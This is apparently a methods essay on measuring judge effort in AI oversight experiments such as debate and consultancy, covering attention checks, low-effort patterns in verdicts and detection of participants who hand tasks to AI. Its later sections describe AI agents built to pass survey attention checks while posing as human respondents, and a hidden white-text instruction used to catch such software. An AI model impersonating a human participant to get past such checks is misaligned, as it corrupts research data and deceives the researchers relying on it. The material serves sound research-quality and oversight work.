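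The hardest objection to answer is that the protocol can change what judges mean by "effort". They might think of reading and comparing speeches in a debate, but of inventing and typing questions in a consultancy. Yu and colleagues found a hint of this in their smaller study, where people who pasted the instructions into the chatbot gave TLX ratings 0.14 points lower than people who wrote their own prompts, but did not finish significantly faster. They concluded that much of the effort of using AI goes into writing the prompt. The evidence is mixed, because in the larger project people who pasted finished much faster but did not give significantly different ratings. Still, a judge could truthfully report high effort after writing several long questions and barely considering the replies.

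Experimenters can reduce the problem by asking about the same activity under every protocol, for example "How much mental effort did you put into checking whether the answer was right?" They can also ask a few pilot judges from each protocol what they had in mind when they chose a number. If debate judges talk about comparing quotations and consultancy judges talk about typing, experimenters need to rewrite the question before comparing the two averages.

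## Attention checks and what passing one shows

Effort ratings depend on what judges are willing to admit and on how they understand the question. Attention checks largely avoid both problems, because each has a known right response that anyone who reads it should be able to give. They are also easy to add and score. But a pass shows only that a person or a program read that one item closely enough to answer it.

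Many researchers do not use attention checks. *Practices in Data-Quality Evaluation* reviewed 3,298 psychology articles from 2022 that used online questionnaires and found that 55% included no evaluation of data quality and another 24% used only one method. Attention checks were the most common method, but only 22% of the articles had them. They are more common in some journals. *Do Attention Checks Work in Removing Thoughtless Responding?* (Lundmark, Krosnick and colleagues, 2025) reports that 42% of the articles in one leading social psychology journal in 2019 used them to exclude participants.

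### Kinds of check

The table gives an example of each main kind of check, written for a study in which judges read the debate about the pilot who abandoned his ship.

| Kind | Sample item | Why a judge might get it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed response | In a list of statements to rate: "Please choose 'slightly disagree' on this line." | Didn't read the line |
| Bogus item | "I have judged more than a million debates." | Didn't read the line, or was joking |
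| Instructional manipulation check | A long paragraph about how people follow arguments, then "Which parts of a debate help you most?" The paragraph ends: "Ignore the question below and type 'pilot' in the box." | Skimmed the paragraph, or didn't realise that the instruction overrides the question |
| Comprehension question | "Can a debater in this study argue for a wrong answer?" | Skipped the instructions, or misunderstood them |
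| Recall question | After the debate has left the screen: "Which debater said the pilot had made a bargain?" | Didn't read the debate, or forgot |

Daniel Oppenheimer, Tom Meyvis and Nicolas Davidenko introduced the instructional manipulation check in 2009. The question and its options look ordinary, so someone skimming answers the question they expected. Survey researchers have also used much shorter bogus items, such as "I work fourteen months in a year" and "I don't have a first name". *Attention check items do not bother participants* found that people don't mind such items in moderation.

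A judge who reads the questionnaire carefully can pass an instructed-response or bogus item even after skipping the whole debate. Comprehension and recall questions can come closer to measuring engagement, because they can cover the material that bears on the verdict. Kane and Barabas (2018), in *No Harm in Checking*, recommend factual questions about the experimental material for this reason. CloudResearch's *Ensuring Data Quality in Online Experiments* also favours task-specific checks over generic ones, though the company has an interest in the subject because it sells access to research participants.

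Questions about the debate test ability and memory as well as attention. A judge can weigh an argument properly, reach a verdict, and then forget which debater made it. The questions may also be harder in a debate, where the judge has to keep two advisers apart, than in a consultancy, which has only one.

One way around this is to ask about something every judge reads before the experiment begins. Kane, Velez and Barabas (2023), in *Analyze the attentive and bypass bias*, propose "mock vignette checks", which are factual questions about a short practice passage. In an oversight study, the passage could be a brief debate that all judges see before the experimenter assigns them to a protocol. The protocol then can't affect who passes. But a judge who reads the practice debate carefully can still lose interest in the real ones, so the experimenter also needs evidence of attention from later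 in the study. Planting errors in the real debates can test both whether judges read them and whether they evaluate what they read.

### Failure rates and agreement between checks

Failure rates vary widely between checks, even among the same people. In the *Within-Subjects Attention Check Study*, a working analysis of 543 American undergraduates, each student answered five checks at the end of an hour-long session. Four came from *The Use and Usefulness of Attention Checks in Behavioral Research*, a 2025 article by Hannah Perfecto and Michael O'Donnell. Only 0.9% of students failed a question about how often they breathe oxygen, and 1.1% failed an instructed-response item. But 17.3% failed an instructional manipulation check, and 19.5% failed a puzzle in which a trophy won't fit into a suitcase because "it's too small" and the student has to say which object is too small.

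Nearly everyone passed the oxygen question, but a fifth of the sample failed the puzzle, so a failure rate alone is not an estimate of how many people were inattentive. The puzzle is also a fairly demanding test of English, and a student could read it carefully and still answer "the trophy".

The two harder checks identified mostly different students. Of the 94 who failed the manipulation check and the 106 who failed the puzzle, only 15 failed both. If the two failures were independent, we would expect about 18 (94 × 106 / 543), so the checks agreed no better than chance. Excluding everyone who failed either check would have removed 185 students, or 34%.

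The researchers also tried to disrupt the attention of about half the students, for example by having them memorise nine letters instead of two or work on a harder word search. Failure rates on the two harder checks rose by less than four points each, which could easily be due to chance. The study therefore found no clear sign that the checks track attention, but this isn't strong evidence that they are insensitive, because the disruption may have worn off before the students reached the check.

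Eye tracking suggests that manipulation checks perform poorly partly because some people read the instruction but misunderstand it. In *Do instructional manipulation checks measure inattention or miscomprehension*, all 21 participants passed a short check and six failed a long one. Some of those six had sped through the long check, but others had spent more time and effort on it than other participants did. The sample is too small to show how often people misunderstand these checks.

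Lundmark and colleagues tested checks on a much larger scale, using 66 online experiments with 194,433 participants. 40% of the participants failed the check, and pass rates in individual experiments varied at least from 34% to 87%. They reasoned that someone who hasn't read the experimental material can't react to it, so the treatment effect should be larger among people who pass a good check than among those who fail. The average effect was 0.06 among those who passed and 0.02 among those who failed.

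The people who failed still showed about a third of the effect, and in 22 of the experiments their results alone were significant in the expected direction, so many of them must have read at least some of the material. Lundmark and colleagues also found large differences between kinds of check. Questions about which version of the material the participant had seen produced the largest gap between those who passed and those who failed, at 0.08. The gap was 0.04 for plain instructed-response items and zero for trap questions of the kind Oppenheimer and colleagues introduced. Different experiments used different checks, so some of this ranking may reflect differences between the experiments. But it fits the eye-tracking result and Kane and Barabas's recommendation, and I would avoid long trap questions in an oversight study.

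Two other assessments also give attention checks only qualified support. Gordon and Cozzolino (2024), in *Checking the Checkers*, found that every kind of check they tested was related to direct measures of attention, but that the most common kind was very poor at distinguishing attentive people from inattentive ones. Gordon works for Prolific, a company researchers use to recruit paid participants. Muszyński (2023), in *Attention checks and how to use them*, reviewed the literature and concluded that researchers still don't know enough about checks to exclude people uncritically for failing them. He recommends using more than one check, avoiding long manipulation checks, choosing checks that participants won't easily recognise, and combining the results with response times.

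### Who fails, and what checks do to later answers

*Surviving the screens* (Blatte and Schaffner, 2026) summarises research in which younger, male, Black and less educated respondents failed attention checks more often, though not every study found this. Some of these differences may reflect familiarity with tests or with the language of the survey. Like a screening test, a check may therefore select for reading ability as well as effort. The judges who pass could then be more accurate than the full group even if the check removed nobody who was inattentive.

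A check can also change how judges behave afterwards, because it reveals that somebody is watching for carelessness. Kung, Kwok and Brown (2018), in *Are Attention Check Questions a Threat to Scale Validity?*, tested this with 816 Mechanical Turk workers answering a questionnaire about helpfulness and conscientiousness at work. In the first of two studies, half the workers found two instructed-response items among the questions. In the second, half answered an instructional manipulation check first. Neither check changed the average answers, and statistical tests suggested that people with and without checks understood the questions in nearly the same way.

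This is reassuring for opinion surveys, but judging a debate is much more like solving a reasoning problem than rating one's own behaviour at work. Kung and colleagues describe experiments by David Hauser and Norbert Schwarz in which people who had just answered a manipulation check spent longer on reasoning problems and relied less on intuition. A check before the first debate might therefore make judges more accurate than they would normally be. That would exaggerate how well a protocol works in ordinary use, and it could bias a comparison between two protocols if one had more checks.

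Experimenters should place the same checks at the same points under every protocol. They can also omit the checks for a random quarter of the judges and compare those judges' accuracy with the others' to test directly whether the checks changed the result.

Some researchers hope that checks will make careless people pay attention again. Blatte and Schaffner tested this in a large American political survey, with respondents who had said they supported both raising and cutting spending on police. They pointed out the contradiction to about half of these respondents and asked whether it was intended. A few pages later, 33% of those prompted contradicted themselves about abortion, compared with 35% of those who weren't, and the prompted respondents didn't slow down either. Earlier studies found that warnings at the start of a survey helped people pass later checks, so a warning may work better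 before people have settled into answering carelessly.

### How many inattentive judges pass

Suppose a study has 400 judges, 60 of whom (15%) are inattentive. An attention check catches 70% of the inattentive judges and fails 5% of the attentive ones. Then 42 inattentive and 17 attentive judges fail, and 18 inattentive judges pass. So 29% of the 59 judges who fail are attentive, and about 5% of the 341 who pass are inattentive.

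The table shows that the results depend heavily on how many judges were inattentive to begin with and on how good the check is. In every row, the check wrongly fails 5% of attentive judges.

| Inattentive judges out of 400 | Share of them the check catches | Judges who fail | Attentive judges among them | Inattentive judges who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 70% | 59 | 17 | 18 |
| 20 | 70% | 33 | 19 | 6 |
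| 160 | 70% | 124 | 12 | 48 |
| 60 | 16% | 27 | 17 | 50 |

When only 20 judges are inattentive, most of those who fail the check were paying attention, which is a good reason not to accuse anyone of carelessness over a single failure. Inattentive judges are likely to be this rare in a study with carefully selected judges, such as the one by Khan and colleagues. With 160 inattentive judges, a failure is much stronger evidence of carelessness, but a pass is weaker evidence of attention, because 17% of the judges who pass are inattentive.

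The last row comes from a 2020 study by Courtney Kennedy and colleagues, cited by Blatte and Schaffner, in which 84% of "bogus" survey respondents passed the usual attention checks. Some of these respondents said they approved of whatever the survey asked about. They could evidently read and follow an instruction, but they didn't consider the questions. A judge who reads everything on the screen and then always accepts the AI's answer would also pass.

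The check in the main example still raises the share of engaged judges from 85% to about 95%. If engaged judges are right 85% of the time and the others guess between two answers, observed accuracy rises from about 80% to 83%. A recall question with four options could catch at most 75% of people who click at random, so a 70% catch rate is optimistic for that kind of question.

A second check helps, but the experimenter has to decide how to combine the two results. Suppose the second check has the same error rates as the first, and mistakes on the two are unrelated. Failing every judge who gets either check wrong would catch 55 of the 60 inattentive judges, but also 33 attentive ones. Failing only judges who get both wrong would catch only one attentive judge, but would miss 31 of the inattentive ones.

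A person's attention also varies over time, which these calculations don't account for. Blatte and Schaffner looked for contradictory answers among respondents whom the polling company YouGov had already screened for speeding, repetitive answers and nonsense. About 2% contradicted themselves on both policing and abortion, and another 7–8% on only one of the two. Someone who clicks at random will support both halves of a contradictory pair only a quarter of the time, so the share of inattentive people was probably higher than these figures.

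Blatte and Schaffner couldn't tell whether the respondents who failed once had briefly lost attention or whether the questions were noisy measures of a stable trait. Either way, a check in the third minute of a 100-minute session is poor evidence of how attentive a judge is at the twentieth verdict. It makes more sense to spread several short checks through the session and report how many judges passed each one.

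### A check hidden in an AI explanation

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) faced the problem of interpreting attention checks in a study that closely resembles an oversight experiment. They recruited people through Prolific to predict which Portuguese university students would drop out, based on data such as grades and tuition debts. For each of 15 students, participants made a first choice, saw an AI system's suggestion, and then made a final choice. The AI was right about 11 of the 15. Depending on the group, it gave no explanation, highlighted the most important data, or explained its suggestion with a bar chart or a text.

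The 150 people who saw bar charts or texts also faced two attention checks. The first, in the final questionnaire, was openly labeled as a test and included the answer to pick, and 8.7% failed it. The second was an instruction inside one of the AI's explanations to choose the wrong answer, which contradicted both the data and the AI's suggestion. Of the people who passed the first check, 87% failed the second, leaving about 18 who passed both.

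Spillner and colleagues first concluded that almost nobody had taken the task seriously. The timing seemed to support this, since participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's explanation in 44.8% of cases. One text explanation was about 270 words long, which would take more than a minute to read at average speed.

The researchers then looked for a group of careless participants to remove, but they found no obvious cluster of very fast ones. Contrary to their expectations, quick decisions were also no less accurate than slower ones.

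| Time taken | First choice correct | Final choice correct |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2 seconds | 65.4% | 75.1% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 66.8% | 73.3% |
| 5 to 20 seconds | 63.4% | 72.7% |
| Over 20 seconds | 64.6% | 66.8% |

The final choices are weaker evidence of engagement than they look, because anyone who always copied the AI would have been right 73% of the time. Participants also decided faster when the AI agreed with them. The AI probably agreed more often on easy cases, so rushing could have reduced accuracy more than the results show.

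The first choices are more convincing, since participants made them before they had an AI suggestion to copy. Being right 65% of the time in under two seconds suggests that a glance at the grades gave them most of the useful information, unless one outcome was much more common than the other among the 15 students. When the AI disagreed with them, participants switched to its answer only 43% of the time, so they weren't simply deferring. Their unaided accuracy was also close to the just under 70% found in an earlier supervised laboratory study.

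The hidden check appeared on the easiest of the 15 cases. Every participant had already chosen the right answer, and the AI agreed with all of them, so they had very little reason to study its explanation. Across the whole study, people took about half as long to make their final choice when the AI agreed with them as when it didn't. The check therefore showed that most people don't read a detailed explanation for a conclusion they have already reached, but not whether they would read one that contradicted them.

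That habit can still be dangerous, because if a judge and an AI make the same mistake, the explanation may be the judge's only chance to notice it. An experimenter would need cases in which both were wrong to measure how often judges miss that chance, but here both were right.

This check has another problem in oversight research. To pass, participants had to obey an instruction in the AI's own text to give an answer they believed was false. Some may have read the instruction, assumed the AI had malfunctioned, and kept their answer. The check would have scored them as inattentive, but a study of whether people can resist misleading AI should count their response as a success. We don't know how many of the 87% did this, though the very short reading times suggest that most did not.

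Spillner and colleagues concluded that they had hidden the check too well and that it didn't measure whether people took the task seriously. A better version would place the instruction visibly outside the AI's text and ask for something harmless, such as clicking a particular word, instead of a false verdict. It would also appear in several cases, including some where the AI disagreed with the participant's first choice. Muszyński's advice to use checks that people won't easily recognise is sound, but the check has to be where a diligent judge would have reason to look.

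### A shifting slider and a memory question

Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, excluded almost a quarter of their participants using two checks. They asked 493 people to decide whether written accounts of events such as operations and car accidents were truthful. A fictitious AI system gave a verdict and a confidence level for each account. The AI was right 89% of the time for half the participants and 54% of the time for the others. People followed the more accurate AI more closely, but they departed further from its verdicts when its confidence was high, especially when it judged an account deceptive.

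The first check required participants to set two sliders to −20 and 33. Some people complained that the slider had moved slightly after they submitted their answer, so the researchers accepted answers within two points of each target. They still excluded 66 people.

Without the complaints, the researchers would probably have removed attentive people because of a fault in the website. Some people whose sliders moved by more than two points may still have been among the 66. The check is very good at stopping random answers. If the sliders ran from −50 to 50, only about one random response in 400 would pass. But the check also tests how precisely someone can move a slider, which is unrelated to how carefully they read the accounts.

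In the second check, after the task, participants had to pick the AI's accuracy from six options. Another 52 people failed and were removed, bringing the total removed to 118. A random guess would be right one time in six, so 52 wrong answers suggest that about 62 people didn't know the answer and about ten of them passed by luck.

This question is much better justified than the slider, because the experiment tested whether the AI's accuracy affects people's trust in it. Anyone who never noticed the accuracy had effectively missed the treatment. But participants might also have noticed the figure, used it, and forgotten it by the end. If one of the two figures is easier to remember, the check would remove different kinds of people from the two groups. Researchers who use a question like this should report how many people failed it in each group.

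The checks also made the study less sensitive. Loconte and colleagues had calculated that they needed 454 participants, but they had 373 left after removing two more for repetitive answers. Experimenters who plan to exclude people can pilot their checks and recruit enough extra judges to replace those they exclude.

### Judges who hand the task to an AI

Until recently, researchers could at least assume that a person had answered the check. In 2025, the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI agent that filled in online surveys and passed 99.8% of standard attention checks. Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026) then showed in *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* that this doesn't take a powerful model. Their agents used three small, freely available language models that run on a single computer. In 600 attempts at a test survey, the agents passed the attention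 checks on both question pages every time.

The agents couldn't see the web page's pictures, but they could read descriptive labels in its code. When Panda and colleagues replaced these labels with meaningless ones, the agents' performance on the picture check fell towards chance. But an agent that also received screenshots still did well, so this defence is unlikely to last.

Attention checks work on people because reading takes effort, and someone unwilling to make that effort will usually fail. An AI agent can read every line with almost no effort from the person being paid, so a perfect record may come from a careful judge or from someone who never looked at the screen. Filtering out judges who fail can even slightly raise the proportion of automated answers, since it removes careless humans but not agents.

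Chatbot use by judges matters more in oversight research than in most surveys. If judges pass the debate to a chatbot, the experiment measures how well an AI judges debates, and it may be the same AI that wrote them. The chatbot may also know the story or be able to find it online, which defeats a design meant to keep the judge from knowing it. Accuracy could easily go up, so the experimenter might mistake widespread cheating for a successful protocol.

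*Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes participants who hand a whole study over to AI from those who use it for part of the study, such as translating the instructions or polishing their writing. A judge who translates a debate into their first language may be more engaged as a result, but one who asks a chatbot which side is right has delegated the judgment that the experiment is meant to study.

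In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the most detailed test of ways to detect AI use. In the summer of 2025, they gave a survey about drones and privacy to 250 people on Prolific and Mechanical Turk and recorded their typing, clicks, copying, pasting and window changes. They suspected participants of using AI if they had copied a passage from the survey and pasted in outside text, pasted something for every written answer, or admitted to using AI. They suspected 8% of participants in the standard Prolific survey and 83.7% of those on Mechanical Turk.

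The table shows how each signal performed across the four groups who were free to copy and paste. Xu and Malkin had no independent record of who used AI, so the figures measure agreement between methods, not the share of AI users each method catches.

| Signal | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Copying and pasting | Flagged all five suspects on Prolific | Misses people who use screenshots and retype the answer |
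| Admitting AI use | 38.8% on Mechanical Turk, nobody on Prolific | Depends on honesty |
| Two people reading the answers | Suspected 17.9%; the main rules had also flagged 80% of these | Depends on AI having a recognisable style |
| Switching tabs often | 79.9% agreement with the main rules | People switch tabs for many reasons |
| Finishing quickly | Suspects took longer, with a median of 607 seconds against 372 | Points the wrong way, and the difference wasn't significant |

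The figure for switching tabs is less impressive than it sounds. Only 46 of the 199 participants were suspects, so a rule that flagged nobody would have agreed with the main rules 77% of the time. Self-reports did badly where they were most needed, since all five suspects on Prolific denied using AI.

The result for speed contradicts what many researchers believe. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from online workers. Of these 100, 44 had noticed AI-generated answers, and almost two thirds of the 44 named unusually fast completion as a sign. But copying questions into a chatbot and reading its replies takes time, so people who use AI this way may spend long enough on the task to look diligent.

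Xu and Malkin also included a multiple-choice comprehension question, which three leading chatbots answered correctly. Yet only 67.4% of the suspected AI users got it right, compared with 90.9% of the others. Xu and Malkin guess that people used AI for the written answers and carelessly clicked through the rest themselves. The gap may also mostly reflect a difference between the two platforms. By my count, 41 of the 46 suspected AI users came from Mechanical Turk, but only eight of the other 153 participants did, so any general problem with that platform would look like an effect of AI use.

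These methods may work less well for judges than for survey respondents. A debate judge often gives a verdict and a confidence rating with two clicks, so there is nothing to paste. A judge could photograph the screen with a phone, ask a chatbot who won, and leave no trace in the browser. Experimenters can make this slightly harder to hide by recording when a judge copies text from the debate and by asking for a short written reason after some verdicts. The written reason gives a judge who uses AI something to paste, and also shows whether the judge can explain the choice.

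Different safeguards catch different participants. Rilla and colleagues found that 45% of participants in a pilot copied or pasted on a page with an open question. In the main study, they blocked copying and pasting, added two tests for bots, and hid an instruction in white text that only software would read. The hidden instruction caught 16 participants, but only two of them had suspicious scores on the behavioural bot test. Several others passed every check but gave identical nonsensical answers.

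Blocking copy and paste has side effects as well. When Xu and Malkin tried it on Mechanical Turk, at least 27.5% of people still seemed to be using AI, and 29.4% gave answers that were irrelevant or just "yes" or "no". Asking people not to use AI may be more useful. On Prolific, the number of people suspected of using AI fell from four in 50 to none with this request. That change is too small to rule out chance, but the request is easy to add.

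Asking people not to use AI also had a surprisingly strong effect on commercial agents. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin ran browser agents from Anthropic, Google and Perplexity 270 times on versions of their survey. Google's agent refused every time because the consent form called for human answers. Anthropic's agent completed 17 of 30 attempts at the standard survey, but none of the 30 at the version with a request not to use AI. Perplexity's agent completed 21 attempts at the standard survey and seven at the version with the request. Agents admitted to being AI in 61 of the 63 surveys they completed.

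Experimenters should therefore include both the request and the question, but they shouldn't assume that the problem is solved. These results come from a few products with their default settings, and companies update such products often. Someone who wants to earn money from surveys can build an agent on an open model, as Panda and colleagues did, and has no reason to choose a model that refuses or discloses that it is an AI.

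### Supervised sessions and known judges

The most direct remedy is to watch people work. Rilla and colleagues suggest live video sessions in which participants answer aloud, and Xu and Malkin suggest recording the screen or using the locked-down browsers that some universities require for exams. A supervisor who watched eight judges at a time would need 50 sessions for 400 judges, or about 83 hours if each session lasted 100 minutes, which many studies can afford.

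Supervision makes it much harder for a judge to use an agent, although they might still consult a phone out of view of the camera. But it doesn't show that the judge is thinking about the debate. It also intrudes on judges' privacy, and judges who know someone is watching may work harder than they normally would. A protocol that succeeds under these conditions might do worse with ordinary raters working alone at home.

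Experimenters can instead recruit judges they already know something about. Michael and colleagues did this with their 19 university employees, and Khan and colleagues came close by using a company that recruits through referrals. An experimenter who works with the same people for weeks can talk to them about their verdicts, and may notice if someone's explanations suddenly change in style.

A vetted online panel is a cheaper version of the same idea. *Evaluating CloudResearch's Approved Group as a solution for problematic data quality* compared Mechanical Turk workers CloudResearch had approved with workers it had blocked. The approved group did better on reading comprehension and attention checks and left the survey window less often when the answers were easy to look up. Blocked workers performed at chance on several measures, and an ordinary sample generally scored between the two groups.

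Platform approval ratings are not a good substitute. Xu and Malkin required ratings above 98% on both Prolific and Mechanical Turk, and still found a tenfold difference in suspected AI use between the two. Cuskley and Sulik (2024) argue in *The burden for high quality online data collection lies with researchers* that researchers are ultimately responsible for data quality, whatever platform they use. An experimenter who relies on a vetted panel should find out how the company vets people, because a panel chosen mainly with attention checks has the weaknesses of those checks.

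Known judges are also fewer and less varied, and they get better at the task with practice. These differences matter most when the experiment is meant to predict how a protocol will perform elsewhere. If the experimenter wants to know how it will perform with a large remote workforce, a reasonable compromise is to assign a random tenth of the judges to supervised sessions and have the rest judge the same debates remotely. If the supervised judges are much less accurate, a likely explanation is that the remote judges had outside help. If the supervised judges are more accurate, they may have tried harder because someone was watching. Similar accuracy in the two groups would be encouraging, but in an experiment with 400 judges, the 40 supervised ones would be too few to rule out a modest amount of cheating among the other 360.

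## Signs of low effort in the verdicts

Supervision and attention checks both alter the session being studied. The experiment collects verdicts anyway, and careless judges may leave patterns in them. Survey researchers have devised many indices for finding such patterns, and the table lists those that best suit oversight experiments.

| Sign | Calculation | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Identical answers | Longest run of the same answer | That answer was right several times running |
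| Favourite position | Share of verdicts for the option shown first | The right answer was there more often |
| Blanket agreement with the AI | Agreement rate where the AI was right, minus the rate where it was wrong | The AI's wrong answers were persuasive |
| Inconsistency | Share of repeated items with matching verdicts | The judge couldn't tell which answer was right |
| Unusual pattern | Easy items missed and hard ones solved, or distance from the average judge | Special knowledge |
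| Thin or copied reason | Word count, or longest run of words shared with the debate | One quotation settled the question |

### Runs and favourite positions

Giving the same answer to a series of questions is called straightlining, and the long-string index is the length of a person's longest run of identical answers. *Straightlining prevalence across domains of social media use* applied the index to 64 consecutive statements and flagged anyone with a run of at least 16. In *More than just noise*, people who failed an instructed-response item had an average longest run of 15.2, compared with 9.3 for everyone else.

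But many straightliners, who give the same answer to every question, are sincere. Reuning and Plutzer (2020), in *Valid vs. Invalid Straightlining*, discuss a life satisfaction scale on which a contented person can honestly agree with every statement. Removing straightliners from one large American survey would have shrunk the sample by 1,198 respondents, or 16.4%. In their simulations, better questions often produced more straightlining, because precise questions about the same thing should get the same answer. In a Dutch panel, Schonlau and Toepoel (2015) found straightlining rates of 15–40% where identical answers were plausible, but below 2% in the first wave where they weren't.

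Goldammer, Stöckli and colleagues (2024), in *Careless responding detection revisited*, tested 14 indices in experiments where some participants were told to answer carelessly. They advise against using the long-string index, which was among the least accurate. Long runs of identical answers are easy to spot, so people who don't want to be caught avoid them, and a paid judge also has reason to avoid them.

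The index is even less useful for verdicts. Suppose a judge gives 20 verdicts, and the correct answer is equally likely to be on the left or the right each time. A judge who never makes a mistake has a 46% chance of choosing the same side at least five times in a row, and so does a judge who flips a coin. The index can detect only someone who keeps clicking on one side, and only over a fair number of verdicts, since one perfect judge in 32 would choose the same side six times out of six.

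Counting all the choices of one position works better, because the choices don't have to be consecutive. A perfect judge would choose one side at least 15 times out of 20 only about 4% of the time. The count is more precise for a whole study. If position alone decides a share b of the verdicts, always in favour of the same position, and the rest split evenly, then

share of verdicts for the favoured position = 0.5 + b/2.

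In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a dataset of human choices between pairs of AI responses, annotators preferred the second response by a margin of 5.1%, as we would expect if b were about 0.05. But stronger AI models may have written more of the second responses, in which case the annotators were right to prefer them. Oversight experimenters can rule out this explanation by balancing the position of the right answer. They can also balance the speaking order, which had a large effect in the experiment by Liu and colleagues.

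The layout of the task can also produce answer patterns. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 annotators to five versions of the same task, which was to mark tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. When the questions about hate speech and offensive language were on the same screen, annotators called 51.6% of the tweets offensive, compared with 54.4% to 59.0% in the other versions.

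In two of those versions, annotators answered one question for all their tweets, then went through the tweets again to answer the other. They labeled 59.0% of tweets offensive when the question about offensiveness came first and 54.4% when it came second. Kern and colleagues suggest that fatigue may have lowered the quality of the second pass. Random assignment makes it unlikely that one version had lazier annotators, so experimenters should check whether a pattern also appears under a different layout before blaming judges for it.

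### Agreement with an AI that is usually right

If the answers' positions are random, a judge who always copies the AI will show no preference for left or right. Constant agreement with the AI is the obvious sign of copying, but a careful judge may also agree every time if the AI is usually right. Suppose a careful judge accepts 95% of the AI's right answers and rejects half of its wrong ones. If the AI is right on 19 of 20 items, this judge has about a one in five chance of agreeing with it on all 20. If the AI is right on only 15, the chance is about one in 70.

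Splitting the items by whether the AI was right is more informative, as it is with fast verdicts. The table does this for four judges working with an AI that is right on 15 of 20 items.

| Judge | Agrees when the AI is right | Agrees when the AI is wrong | Difference in rates | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always agrees | 15 of 15 | 5 of 5 | 0 points | 75% |
| Checks, with some mistakes | 12 of 15 | 2 of 5 | 40 points | 75% |
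| Checks well | 14 of 15 | 1 of 5 | 73 points | 90% |
| Flips a coin (average) | 7.5 of 15 | 2.5 of 5 | 0 points | 50% |

The judge who always agrees with the AI and the one who checks its answers but makes some mistakes both score 75%, but only the second judge's verdicts depend on whether the AI is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, similarly argues that accepting everything from an accurate system can produce good results but is merely compliance.

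*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) shows that a rise in accuracy can be misleading. In its experiment, 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI that was right on 75% of the cars. Some participants saw only the AI's overall advice, while others also saw explanations, separate assessments of the photos and specifications, or both. Accuracy was 61.8% with the overall advice alone and 66.9% with both additions.

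The extras mostly made people agree more. With them, people accepted right advice 77.4% of the time, up from 67.8%, but rejected wrong advice only 35.4% of the time, down from 43.8%. The difference between their agreement rates on right and wrong advice barely changed, from 11.6 points to 12.8, so there is no sign that they became better at spotting errors. Because only a quarter of the advice was wrong, the drop in rejections is uncertain, and even people with the extras would have been right more often if they had accepted all the advice.

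A judge can check carefully and still be fooled, so a small difference between the two rates doesn't prove low effort. A judge who catches a fifth of the AI's errors will still agree with all five wrong answers about a third of the time. Five items are too few to accuse an individual judge of low effort, so the comparison works best for whole protocols or for judges who have seen many wrong answers.

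Experimenters can learn more by also asking for a verdict before showing the AI's answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts cases where the AI could change the outcome into four types. A person who starts out right can keep their answer or be misled by a wrong AI answer, and a person who starts out wrong can switch to the AI's right answer or miss the chance. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts someone as accepting advice only if their first answer differed from the AI's, which avoids treating independent agreement as deference.

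In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering questions with AI help missed 3.9% of their chances to adopt a correct answer and were misled in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. The rate of being misled rose above 10% when two AI systems agreed on the same wrong answer. The disadvantage of asking judges for a first verdict is that they may think harder than they otherwise would.

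This analysis suits consultancy better than debate, where AI debaters defend both answers and the judge may not know which one the AI would give if asked directly. In debate, experimenters can instead check whether judges use shortcuts, such as always siding with the longer speech. They can compare how often judges side with the longer speech when it defends the right answer and when it defends the wrong one.

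### Changing answers to the same question

If judges see some items twice, the simplest measure of consistency is

consistency = matching pairs of verdicts / repeated items.

Judges can be shown the same question twice and scored on how often their two verdicts match. A judge who guesses at random between two options scores 0.5 on average. The options should swap places the second time, so that a judge who always clicks on the left contradicts themselves on every repeat. A judge who always copies the AI will still get a perfect score.

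Careful judges can look inconsistent when the items are hard. If a judge would choose one answer 95% of the time, two independent verdicts will match about 90% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²). If the item is harder and the judge would choose one answer only 60% of the time, the verdicts will match 52% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected from guessing. Repeated items are therefore most useful when a judge who tries can usually solve them.

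Ghafouri and colleagues describe four consistency tests for the human ratings that developers use to train AI systems. The tests check whether people give the same answer at different times, under different wordings and in different presentation orders, and whether their answers to related items are compatible. On a 100-point scale, the researchers generally count two scores as consistent if they differ by no more than about 15 points.

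Ghafouri and colleagues applied some of these tests to two datasets. PRISM contains people's scores for chatbot replies. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) contains ratings from 100 people of the harmfulness of the same 150 requests to an AI. When they compared pairs of similar items rated by the same person, the scores were at least 15 points apart in 20% of the PRISM pairs and 36% of the PluriHarms pairs. A broader selection of pairs raised the PRISM figure to about 55%.

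Some of the contradictions were extreme. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave harm ratings of 100 and 0 to two differently worded requests for help defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

Ghafouri and colleagues then calculated an inconsistency ratio for each person and harm theme in PluriHarms:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's ratings within a theme / average variance in random groups of their ratings.

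A ratio well below 1 means the person rated items on the same theme more similarly than items chosen at random. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Ghafouri and colleagues also simulated small panels by repeatedly drawing five raters for each request and taking the majority view on whether it was harmful.

The paper's headline result is that filtering out inconsistent raters flipped the majority label for 18.6% of requests. But its appendix gives only 11.3% for that comparison, with 17 of the 150 labels flipping when only the more consistent half of raters was used. Using only the less consistent half flipped 11. The headline figure seems to be the sum of the two, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%.

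Even the smaller number is large enough to matter, but it doesn't show that filtering made the labels better. Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline requests, so any filter that shifted the average rating would probably flip the verdict on some of them. A rater can also get a very low ratio by rating on topic alone, for example by giving every request about weapons an 80 and every request about privacy a 20. Someone who reads closely and separates mild requests from serious ones within each theme has a higher ratio and looks less consistent. Rating by topic would also give high scores to mild requests on alarming topics, which could explain part of the 13-point gap.

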